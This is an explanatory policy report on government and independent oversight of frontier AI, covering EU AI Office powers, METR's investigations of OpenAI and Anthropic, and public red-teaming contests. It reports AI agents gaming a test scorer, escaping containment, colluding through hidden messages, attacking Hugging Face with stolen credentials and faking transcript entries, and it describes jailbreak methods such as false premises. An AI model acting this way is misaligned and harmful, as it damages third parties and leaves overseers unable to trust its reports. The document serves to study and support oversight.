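The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how they monitor its use after release, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. More than 30 companies also got questions about copyright.

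If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. The possible fine gives companies more reason to answer than a voluntary request would, but they still write the answers themselves.

By then the Commission had evidence that incident reporting was incomplete. OpenAI had notified the EU of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Euractiv reported. But the Commission acknowledged that the company had failed to file a required report on an earlier incident, in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. A broad definition of an incident entitles officials to a report, but they still have to find out when a company hasn't sent one.

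In the autumn the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests. Both companies had already voluntarily supplied documents that the office judged insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). That judgment alone would not justify a compliance test under Article 92, because the office can run one only if a company's answers to a formal request fall short.

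The scientific panel helped write the questions. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, and say whether the breach had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. California's attorney general said the state's subpoenas had brought mostly public material from OpenAI, but an incomplete answer to the Commission could bring a fine based on the company's worldwide turnover.

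On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening an investigation would start the procedure that can end in a fine, but it would not mean that either company had broken the law.

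| Power | What the law allows | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | Requests to many developers in August, and to OpenAI and Anthropic about escapes in the autumn |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Test it with up to employee-level access, or appoint experts to do so | None announced |
| Require measures (Article 93) | Have risks reduced, or a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None announced |
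| Impose fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced; investigations reportedly planned |

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the Act didn't apply to the tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*.

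Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it "never envisaged the problems we are now seeing with rogue agent escapes". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market.

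An unnamed Commission official answered that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for a law that covers escapes, but it doesn't show that the AI Act covers them.

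The Commission has also taken a broader position, telling Soares that developers' duties to assess and reduce risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. The two statements are compatible if the duties exist throughout development but the Commission enforces them only after something has gone wrong outside. On that view, OpenAI's offence would be failing to properly assess the risk of an escape, rather than the escape itself. People familiar with the planned investigations described this approach to Bloomberg.

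The exemption's limits may help the Commission more than the virus comparison does. The exemption covers only work done before a model's release, so it would not protect a company testing a model already on sale in the EU. It also excludes testing in "real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing that a developer does deliberately, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data on a system's intended use. An agent that breaks out of a simulation by accident doesn't fit that definition well.

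Models that a company uses only internally are another difficult case. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack, and argues that such models may still fall under the Act. The Act's explanatory text partly supports her. It exempts an in-house model from the duties when the company uses it for purely internal work that is not essential to a product or service and does not affect people's rights. If OpenAI relied on the model to build ChatGPT, the model might not qualify for this exemption. If OpenAI was only experimenting with it, Scannell's argument is stronger.

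Scannell's reading seems closer to the text for a model that has never been used outside the laboratory, and the Commission's is stronger for one that a company already sells or depends on. The dispute also affects government testing. If the exemption is as broad as he says, the AI Office can't demand access to Wren until its developer releases it, whereas AISI and its American counterpart often test models earlier under voluntary agreements. Even under the Commission official's reading, the AI Office would have little power to require tests before release.

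### Who could run a test

According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. AISI, which had no laws to enforce, had more than 100 technical staff that month. The EU unit's experts presumably also have to help assess companies' reports and answers, which leaves fewer people to build tests.

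*The New York Times* found in September that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement of the Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The AI Office has since gained a lead scientific adviser for model testing, Mätzler writes. It can also get help from the EU's cybersecurity agency. By June, Anthropic had offered that agency access to its Mythos model.

The Commission has also contracted METR and other outside specialists to help officials recognise signs that a model might evade human control, the Irish Times (2026) reported in March. This work is more limited than an Article 92 evaluation. Before appointing an expert to carry out such an evaluation, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but the organisations best able to test frontier models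 have often learned how by working with the developers. The rule does not automatically exclude these organisations, though a developer may object to the Commission's choice.

The Commission can get experts most quickly from the scientific panel because it can appoint members directly, without a public call. The panel has 60 members, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts* (2026). The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page says they serve renewable two-year terms and mostly work in universities. On 23 November they were still deciding the scope of their first work on evaluations, hacking and loss of control. A professor can write a good question about containment in an afternoon, but simulated networks can take much longer to build, and AISI needed five months and a specialist security firm for its hardest one.

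### What the power is worth without a larger team

In September a Commission spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, agrees that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs, but told Soares that it still needs political backing, resources and technical expertise. In an open letter, campaigners, researchers and two members of the parliament argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as evaluation results and computing use, according to Uuk.

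An unused power can still change what companies report. Wren's developer will probably take more care over its model report if officials can rerun the tests and a misleading answer could cost €600 million. The power also gives the EU some protection from what happened to AISI in September, when the White House asked American companies to withhold new models. A company that sold a model in the EU would risk a fine if it refused the Commission. But the power would probably not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations.

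This threat works only if the Commission can tell a good test from a bad one. If Wren's developer reported a low hacking score from a weak test, an inexperienced team with full access to Wren could repeat the test and appear to confirm the score. The developer would then have official support for a result that an expert team could have overturned, and the public would be worse off than if nobody had checked.

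Enforcement can also be slow. The evaluation could take months, and the company then has at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that companies can meanwhile say they have fixed the problem or switched to a different model. A slow investigation can still lead to a penalty, but it is a poor way to stop a dangerous model that is already in use.

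More staff would help the AI Office more than a larger computing budget, since AISI's testing software is free and even its hardest hacking test is cheap to run. The Office could start by rerunning the test behind one hacking score in a developer's model report, with a better scaffold and a much larger token budget. Choosing a model already on sale in the EU would avoid the dispute over the research exemption. A few skilled people could probably do the work.

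## Nonprofit testers: METR's two investigations of 2026

METR, one of the outside specialists working for the European Commission, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. It can work inside an AI company only if the company agrees. In August 2026 it published an investigation of the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, and in October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For both, METR's staff read material that the companies had kept from the public.

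### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. Each agent had to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag as proof. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into that way, and the agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

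In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all downloaded software through the same internal store. On 8 July one agent began leaving messages there as folder names. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the store.

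Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not submit these flags because they believed the automatic scorer would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, but OpenAI had never set one up, so the calculated flags would apparently have passed. Some agents recruited others with little budget left and pressed them to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that might help the group.

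On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on the platform would reveal how the scorer worked. The next day they uploaded malicious datasets, and one agent ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help their peers. Activity fell on 12 July, when many runs ended, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July.

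OpenAI first said, according to The Decoder, that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Better protection for answer keys would stop an agent that only seeks answers, but an agent trying to learn how it is being judged has a reason to attack any computer that holds test records, including a government's.

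### What the investigators could see

OpenAI invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for two days at the end of July. It later asked them back twice, for six days in all. They read the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). They could not have obtained this evidence by testing the model again, because OpenAI had shut it down. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents and was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release.

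For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted in a draft that their data was incomplete, it supplied 1,196 transcripts selected more broadly, some of which they already had. To look for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. This check would be a good way for officials to catch a company that hands over only convenient transcripts, but it would not work if the company had also removed messages from the board.

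Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent of the agents. Sol overlooked data, invented differences between two datasets and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit harmful code under an innocent description, and Sol did not make clear that the agent had acted maliciously. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol had lied to them, but three people could not have read so much in six days without it. They used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free, equal to 4 per cent of the American testing centre's annual appropriation.

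The transcripts were not entirely reliable either, since at least 96 of them, about 7 per cent, contained faked entries that showed one command while the agent ran another. The fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious tests. But AISI also relies on transcripts to catch cheating, and a model that could falsify them convincingly would deceive government testers as easily as it would its developer.

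### What OpenAI left out of the investigation

The investigators agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's response. They did not cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. The investigation therefore covered the agents' instructions but did not assess how secure the test environment was, and Arnold and Llerena think an official would need to know both.

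OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private version had more than 100. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it in the text. In a footnote, they acknowledged knowing that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing future access.

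By invitation, METR received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, far more than California's attorney general says his subpoenas produced. The published analysis ran to 91 pages, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had much less to fear from researchers who could not fine it and had agreed not to judge its safeguards.

### Anthropic's public and private reports

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and gave METR a fuller, internal version. METR's October review covered only the section on whether misalignment could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that this risk was low. It claims, among other things, that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe, unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from other kinds of misalignment.

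For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the internal report. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement that the risk was low therefore offers little reassurance about later models, which may be more capable.

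The examples that lowered the reviewers' opinion of Anthropic's monitoring appeared only in the internal version. An official who had only the public report could not have reached that view, and the public still doesn't know what the examples were.

METR found a similar difference in November, when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public report put the speedup at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

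In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If that threshold was a doubling, as the figures suggest, readers of the public report would have assumed a safety margin that Anthropic privately doubted.

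Preparing material for an outsider can also improve a company's own disclosures. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins that summer. It found three of them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to analyse, its staff came across a set that the search had missed, which led them to the fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious.

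All these examples come from one company, which was unusually willing to let outsiders investigate. Even so, the fuller evidence was less favourable each time. An official who has only a developer's public report would be wise to treat its conclusions as the most favourable ones the evidence allows.

### Access that a company can withdraw

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that similar ties would probably disqualify an accountant from an audit.

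METR's published work suggests that these ties have not made it compliant. Before the October criticism, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review but neither did so nor redacted anything. Outsiders might never hear of a review that a company did veto.

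On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto and limited redactions to narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

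Three weeks later, METR published its assessment of research speed under a broader redaction rule. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it because the details could help other AI developers move faster. This is a fair reason to keep them from the public, though not necessarily from a government. Readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

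Anthropic compares the new arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the state, and a bank cannot send them away because it dislikes their findings. METR needs an invitation, so a developer can avoid this kind of scrutiny by never inviting it. METR wants companies to log incidents of misbehaviour and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. The companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse as long as this is voluntary.

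METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than an ordinary auditor. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, although it accepted free computing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should also hold no shares in a company they assess. A nonprofit that refuses companies' fees has to find donors or public money, which limits how many companies it can examine.

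### Testers without an invitation

Suppose an academic finds a jailbreak for Wren without asking its developer first. If Wren's terms of service forbid attacks on its safeguards, the developer could close her account, and she might fear a lawsuit or prosecution under hacking laws. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues want to protect such researchers and give them a proper way to report what they find (*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, 2025).

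They propose that researchers follow agreed rules of engagement and report flaws on a standard form that makes them easier to reproduce and rank by urgency. Developers would accept reports about many kinds of flaw, as they already do for ordinary security bugs, and offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. Better shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect. That matters for Wren because a jailbreak that works on one chatbot often works on others.

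Companies and governments have adopted parts of this. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators for their testing or findings, if the evaluators meet conditions such as not endangering the public. The promise covers evaluators the developer has given access to, so it may not help the academic. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes, published a safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid rewards for some jailbreaks, though on subjects they chose, and OpenAI required testers to sign a confidentiality agreement for its 2025 biology jailbreak reward.

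American law offers only partial protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the ban on bypassing technical locks.

Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, which was reported to the government by telephone, shows why a common reporting channel would be useful. If Amazon had sent a standard report to Anthropic, the government's testers and other developers at the same time, the recipients could have checked early whether rival models gave the same answers.

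A safe harbour would let researchers choose their own subjects, which METR could not do at OpenAI. But it would not give them internal transcripts or a version of the model with reduced safeguards, so these researchers would complement invited testers rather than replace them.

### Licensing private verifiers or hiring public staff

Governments could make outside checks compulsory without doing the testing themselves. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that the government set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies they would regulate. Supporters of a closely related idea call the licensed bodies independent verification organisations.

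California's new law on independent assessments, SB 813, began as a proposal of this kind. An early version would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given the developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. The defence would reward developers for having their models tested, but if one of these bodies certified Wren after a poor test, people whom Wren harmed could find it harder to win compensation. The draft Great American AI Act also provides for licensed auditors.

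Private verifiers could pay more than AISI and start work before a ministry had finished recruiting. But a developer who chooses and pays its verifier might look for a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had this conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities that later failed. A government could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but only if it employed people who could recognise a weak test.

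Licensing also requires an agreed standard for verifying models. Cotra (2026), who was one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass. Her objection applies less to hacking tests, because it is clear whether a model has taken over a simulated network. Governments could sensibly license verifiers for hacking tests first, and wait before asking anyone to certify that a model is under control.

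Public employees have other advantages, since they can handle secrets about nuclear weapons and pass a finding directly to somebody with the power to act on it. But public employment does not guarantee testers access, since AISI also depends on companies' consent, and it can expose them to political pressure. In June 2026 the Trump administration told its own testing centre to stop publishing, while METR published its investigations that summer and autumn. A country that relied only on government testers would lose its main independent source of results whenever officials found those results inconvenient.

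It would be better if a regulator chose and paid the outside investigators and set their questions, and the company had to supply the data. The European Commission can already appoint experts to evaluate a model, and the Federation of American Scientists has proposed a similar role for federally funded research centres. If a regulator had appointed the three people who went to OpenAI, they could have examined the company's safeguards and its delay in noticing the attack. OpenAI's engineers might have been less forthcoming, so the regulator would also have needed staff who knew which transcripts to demand.

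## Red-teaming exercises open to the public

A regulator that appoints outside investigators would usually choose specialists, but governments have also backed exercises in which ordinary people, or professionals such as doctors, try to make AI models fail. Participants have found many everyday errors and supplied data for later tests. It is much less clear whether developers have fixed their models as a result.

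### The 2023 contest at DEF CON

In August 2023, 2,244 people attacked chatbots in a contest at DEF CON, the hacker convention in Las Vegas. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, supplied models, and the White House supported the contest. The organisers wanted a wider range of testers than companies usually hire, so they brought in community college students and residents of Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa.

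Each participant had 50 minutes to attempt as many of the 21 challenges as possible, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. They could try to make a model get a sum wrong, invent a mountain range or declare one group of people less valuable than another. Independent judges awarded points, and the top three contestants won graphics processors worth about $4,500 each.

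The judges accepted 76 per cent of the submissions on faulty mathematics and 61 per cent of those on made-up geography, ITPro Today reported. More than half succeeded in extracting a hidden credit card number or gaining administrator rights on a fictitious company's network. Only 20 per cent succeeded in getting a chatbot to excuse human rights violations such as forced child labour.

The 76 per cent means that the judges agreed with about three in four claims to have found faulty mathematics. These percentages do not measure how often chatbots make such mistakes, because participants held 17,469 conversations but made only 2,702 submissions, presumably of the attempts they thought had worked.

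The results are more informative about which attacks work. Telling a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 tries. Asking a question with a false premise was far more effective. One contestant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy. Qatar is not a significant producer, but the chatbot described the country's "large reserves of high-quality iron ore".

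ITPro Today also reported that chatbots mostly resisted requests to play an evil twin or a kindly grandmother. But the organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists role play and story-writing among the successful strategies. Perhaps the models resisted only the best-known scripts.

People can easily give a chatbot a false premise by accident. The organisers warn that users who share their opinions and personal details, as they would in conversation, may steer a chatbot towards the answer they want to hear. An expert focused on inventing jailbreaks could miss this problem, although it probably affects far more users than jailbreaks do.

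Alan Mislove, an official in the White House science office, wrote after the event that outside red teaming could make AI companies more accountable, according to ExecutiveGov's *White House Official Says External Red-Team Assessments of LLMs Could Improve AI* (2023). The organisers made that harder by releasing the conversations without the companies' names. The eight systems were also hard to compare because some were research models with little safety training and others had extra filters. Outsiders therefore could not use the data to choose the safest chatbot or check later whether a particular company had fixed its system.

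Employees of Google and Cohere, two of the companies being tested, helped write the results report, and all the partners could review it in advance. The authors say their analysis was independent.

### NIST's pilot

NIST, the parent agency of the American testing centre, included public red teaming in its 2024 pilot, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The nonprofit Humane Intelligence, one of the DEF CON organisers, recruited the red team online. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any adult living in the United States could join and that 457 people enrolled.

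Kennedy and colleagues write that the volunteers attacked three models in September and October. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports seven applications from five organisations in the whole pilot. The counts may differ because the volunteers had access to only some of the applications, or because several applications used the same model.

The volunteers tried to get a television guide to reveal plot twists, a meal planner to ignore the user's diet, and a travel assistant to give false information, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. NIST (2025) meant each task to represent a more serious risk. Spoilers stood for private or dangerous information, for example, and ignored diets for the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. An application also failed if it withheld information it was allowed to give, so it could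 not do well by refusing everything.

Harmless substitutes, such as television spoilers, let the public take part without handling dangerous material. But developers work much harder to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb than from revealing how a series ends, so a model that reveals the ending may still refuse to explain bomb-making. The pilot did not test whether models that fail at one also tend to fail at the other.

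NIST also tested the applications with fixed prompts and with people using them normally. Annotators assessed the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. The table gives its three example results.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel assistant | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
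| B, television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Red teaming produced the worst score only for the travel assistant. The meal planner did worst on NIST's eight fixed prompts, most of which asked for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs with a complication such as a nut allergy or coeliac disease. The television guide did worst in normal use, mainly because of the users' own answers, although the annotators thought it had done slightly worse in red teaming.

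The comparison is rough because the three kinds of test used different questions, but it supports NIST's decision to use all three. When NIST announced the programme, it warned that red teaming cannot directly show what happens in regular use, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

Annotators also had trouble deciding whether an application had broken its rules. In one set of judgements they found a violation 185 times and no violation 445 times, and could not decide 111 times. These figures cover all three kinds of test, and some conversations had more than one annotator, so they do not show how many failures the volunteers found.

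Technical.ly reported before the pilot began that about 20 people would work on it, none of them full time. NIST published the results in November 2025, roughly a year after the volunteers had finished. By then the companies had probably changed their products. NIST also did not name the applications in its example results, so readers could not tell which meal planner had done so badly.

The methods stay useful for longer. NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* offers the evaluation plan and testing software to anyone who wants to repeat the exercise. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that agencies and industries could adjust the scores in later rounds to the risks they are willing to accept.

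### The unpublished CAMLIS report

The 30 volunteers with the highest scores went on to a more demanding exercise that October at CAMLIS, a computer security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Humane Intelligence organised it with a US government partner that Kennedy and colleagues do not name. Four developers had applied to have their office software tested, which included tools that answered questions about documents or generated video. The volunteers split into two teams, looked for six kinds of failure, and judged how useful NIST's guidance on generative AI was for this work.

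One tester from the online round, who has a doctorate in the humanities, wrote in *Red Teaming 2* that people could often get round the safeguards with ordinary language. This suggests the online round was a good way to find talented testers whom a security company might never have interviewed.

The same participant later wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the group's report on the weaknesses and attacks had never been published. The post points to the date, January 2025, when President Trump took office, and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions, but gives no direct evidence of a political decision. *Wired* ran a story about the work in August 2025.

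The four developers may have learned about flaws in their own systems, since engineers attended the event. Other companies could not check their products against the full findings. Although the government helped organise the testing, most of those who could have used the results never received the report.

### Testers with a particular language or profession

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran a red-teaming challenge with Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024. More than 350 people across nine countries tested four language models for biased stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). Some took part in person in Singapore and others online. The organisers ran the challenge because most red teaming focuses on Western concerns, according to the University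 of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024).

Suppose Wren writes a short story in Thai whose villain comes from a poor province and speaks its dialect. A small English-speaking team could translate the story and find nothing wrong with it, but a Thai tester might recognise an old insult about people from that province. Hiring more jailbreak experts in London would not fix this unless some of them knew Thailand well.

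South Korea's first public challenge, in April 2024, also used local systems. *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge 2024* (2024), from the Korean technology company NAVER, describes participants attacking Korean language models that were already publicly available. NAVER was the main partner and presents the event as an industry effort.

In January 2025 the US Defense Department announced that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts had tested three language models for possible use in military medicine, to summarise clinical notes and give medical advice. Humane Intelligence helped run this exercise too. The testers reported more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases, and the department planned to turn the results into benchmarks for future products.

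A doctor will notice when a summary leaves out a patient's drug allergy, which a jailbreak expert could easily overlook. However, the 800 findings were only possible weaknesses and may include duplicates and false alarms. As a potential customer, the department also had an advantage over most organisers, because it could decline to buy a product that failed the new benchmarks. Volunteers at DEF CON had no way to make a company read the data.

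Local knowledge can be even more specific. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* cites an organiser who said community colleges are good places to recruit because each has its own industries and problems. He gave the example of students who work as both loggers and metalworkers in an area with a deteriorating coast.

### Later contests with stricter tests

The DEF CON contest changed considerably in 2024. Participants tested a single model and reported behaviour that significantly contradicted its model card, a document describing how it was supposed to behave. CSET (2024) reports that they had to show that a prompt was statistically likely to produce the bad answer, and that they could repeat the prompt with Inspect, AISI's free testing software.

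A finding is more useful to a developer when the same prompt often reproduces the failure. If Wren insults a user once in 1,000 attempts, its developer may struggle to find the cause or tell whether a repair has worked. If a prompt produces an insult half the time, 20 attempts after the repair will probably show whether it helped. The stricter rules required more work from the organisers, whose judges spent the whole weekend assessing reports by hand.

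In March and April 2025, AISI backed a month-long public contest to attack AI agents. Participants tried to make the agents misbehave in 44 specific ways, including leaking secrets. Many agents had simulated tools, so participants could try to make them take harmful actions as well as give harmful answers. Gray Swan (2025), the security company that ran the contest, counted 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and 62,000 successes, a rate of about 3.4 per cent.

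The prizes totaled $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack. That total is roughly a year's pay for one researcher at the top of AISI's advertised scale, but it excludes Gray Swan's costs of running the platform and the models. Many of the 62,000 successful attacks may have been variations on the same trick, so they should not be counted as separate flaws.

The models were anonymous during the contest, which kept participants from concentrating on well-known models. Afterwards, Gray Swan kept seven of them anonymous at the developers' request. AISI could still learn from the attacks, but customers could not find out how those seven had performed.

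### What volunteers cannot test

A large crowd does not make up for short sessions. If all 2,244 people at DEF CON used their full 50 minutes, they spent about 1,870 hours on the models. Divided among eight models and 21 challenges, that is about 11 hours for each challenge on each model, split among people who each spent a few minutes on it. Participants therefore had little chance to develop the kind of attack that took AISI's experts more than seven hours.

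Volunteers also lack the knowledge to judge the most dangerous answers, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Organisers could recruit chemists, but publishing the chemists' successful conversations, as the DEF CON organisers did with their volunteers' conversations, would help criminals.

Public exercises are also limited by which models developers can safely share. Kennedy and colleagues describe their three exercises as tests of "aligned production models", meaning models with safety training that are already in use. A developer would be reckless to give 457 strangers an unreleased model or one with reduced safeguards, since any of them could leak its answers or use it for a real attack. Public exercises therefore mostly find faults that customers could already have encountered.

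The 2025 contest showed that the public can test agents on short tasks in a simulation. Long tasks are much harder to open to the public. A run on AISI's hardest simulated network can last more than a day, and someone has to keep the agent contained and review what it did. Even AISI's staff have failed to contain agents, so it would be unwise to let hundreds of members of the public run such agents from home.

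Most public exercises also involve only prompts. CSET notes that testing the software around a model takes different skills and a different environment.

### The argument for regular public exercises

Kennedy and colleagues want governments to use these exercises more widely. They argue that AI laboratories, the companies that build products on their models, and public bodies all share responsibility for safety. But most people who can test models at scale work for the laboratories. A small company that builds a hospital booking service on Wren may not be able to afford a red team, and may trust Wren's developer to have found the problems.

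Kennedy and colleagues also criticise the laboratories' own testing. In-house testers may be too similar to one another, know too much about the product, or look for the harms their employer has listed rather than those users would name. General lists of AI risks are hard to apply because what counts as harmful depends partly on where people use the model. A public exercise could draw testers from a whole country, let smaller companies submit their products, and give a public body some influence over what the testers look for. Kennedy and colleagues think most countries developing AI could copy this approach.

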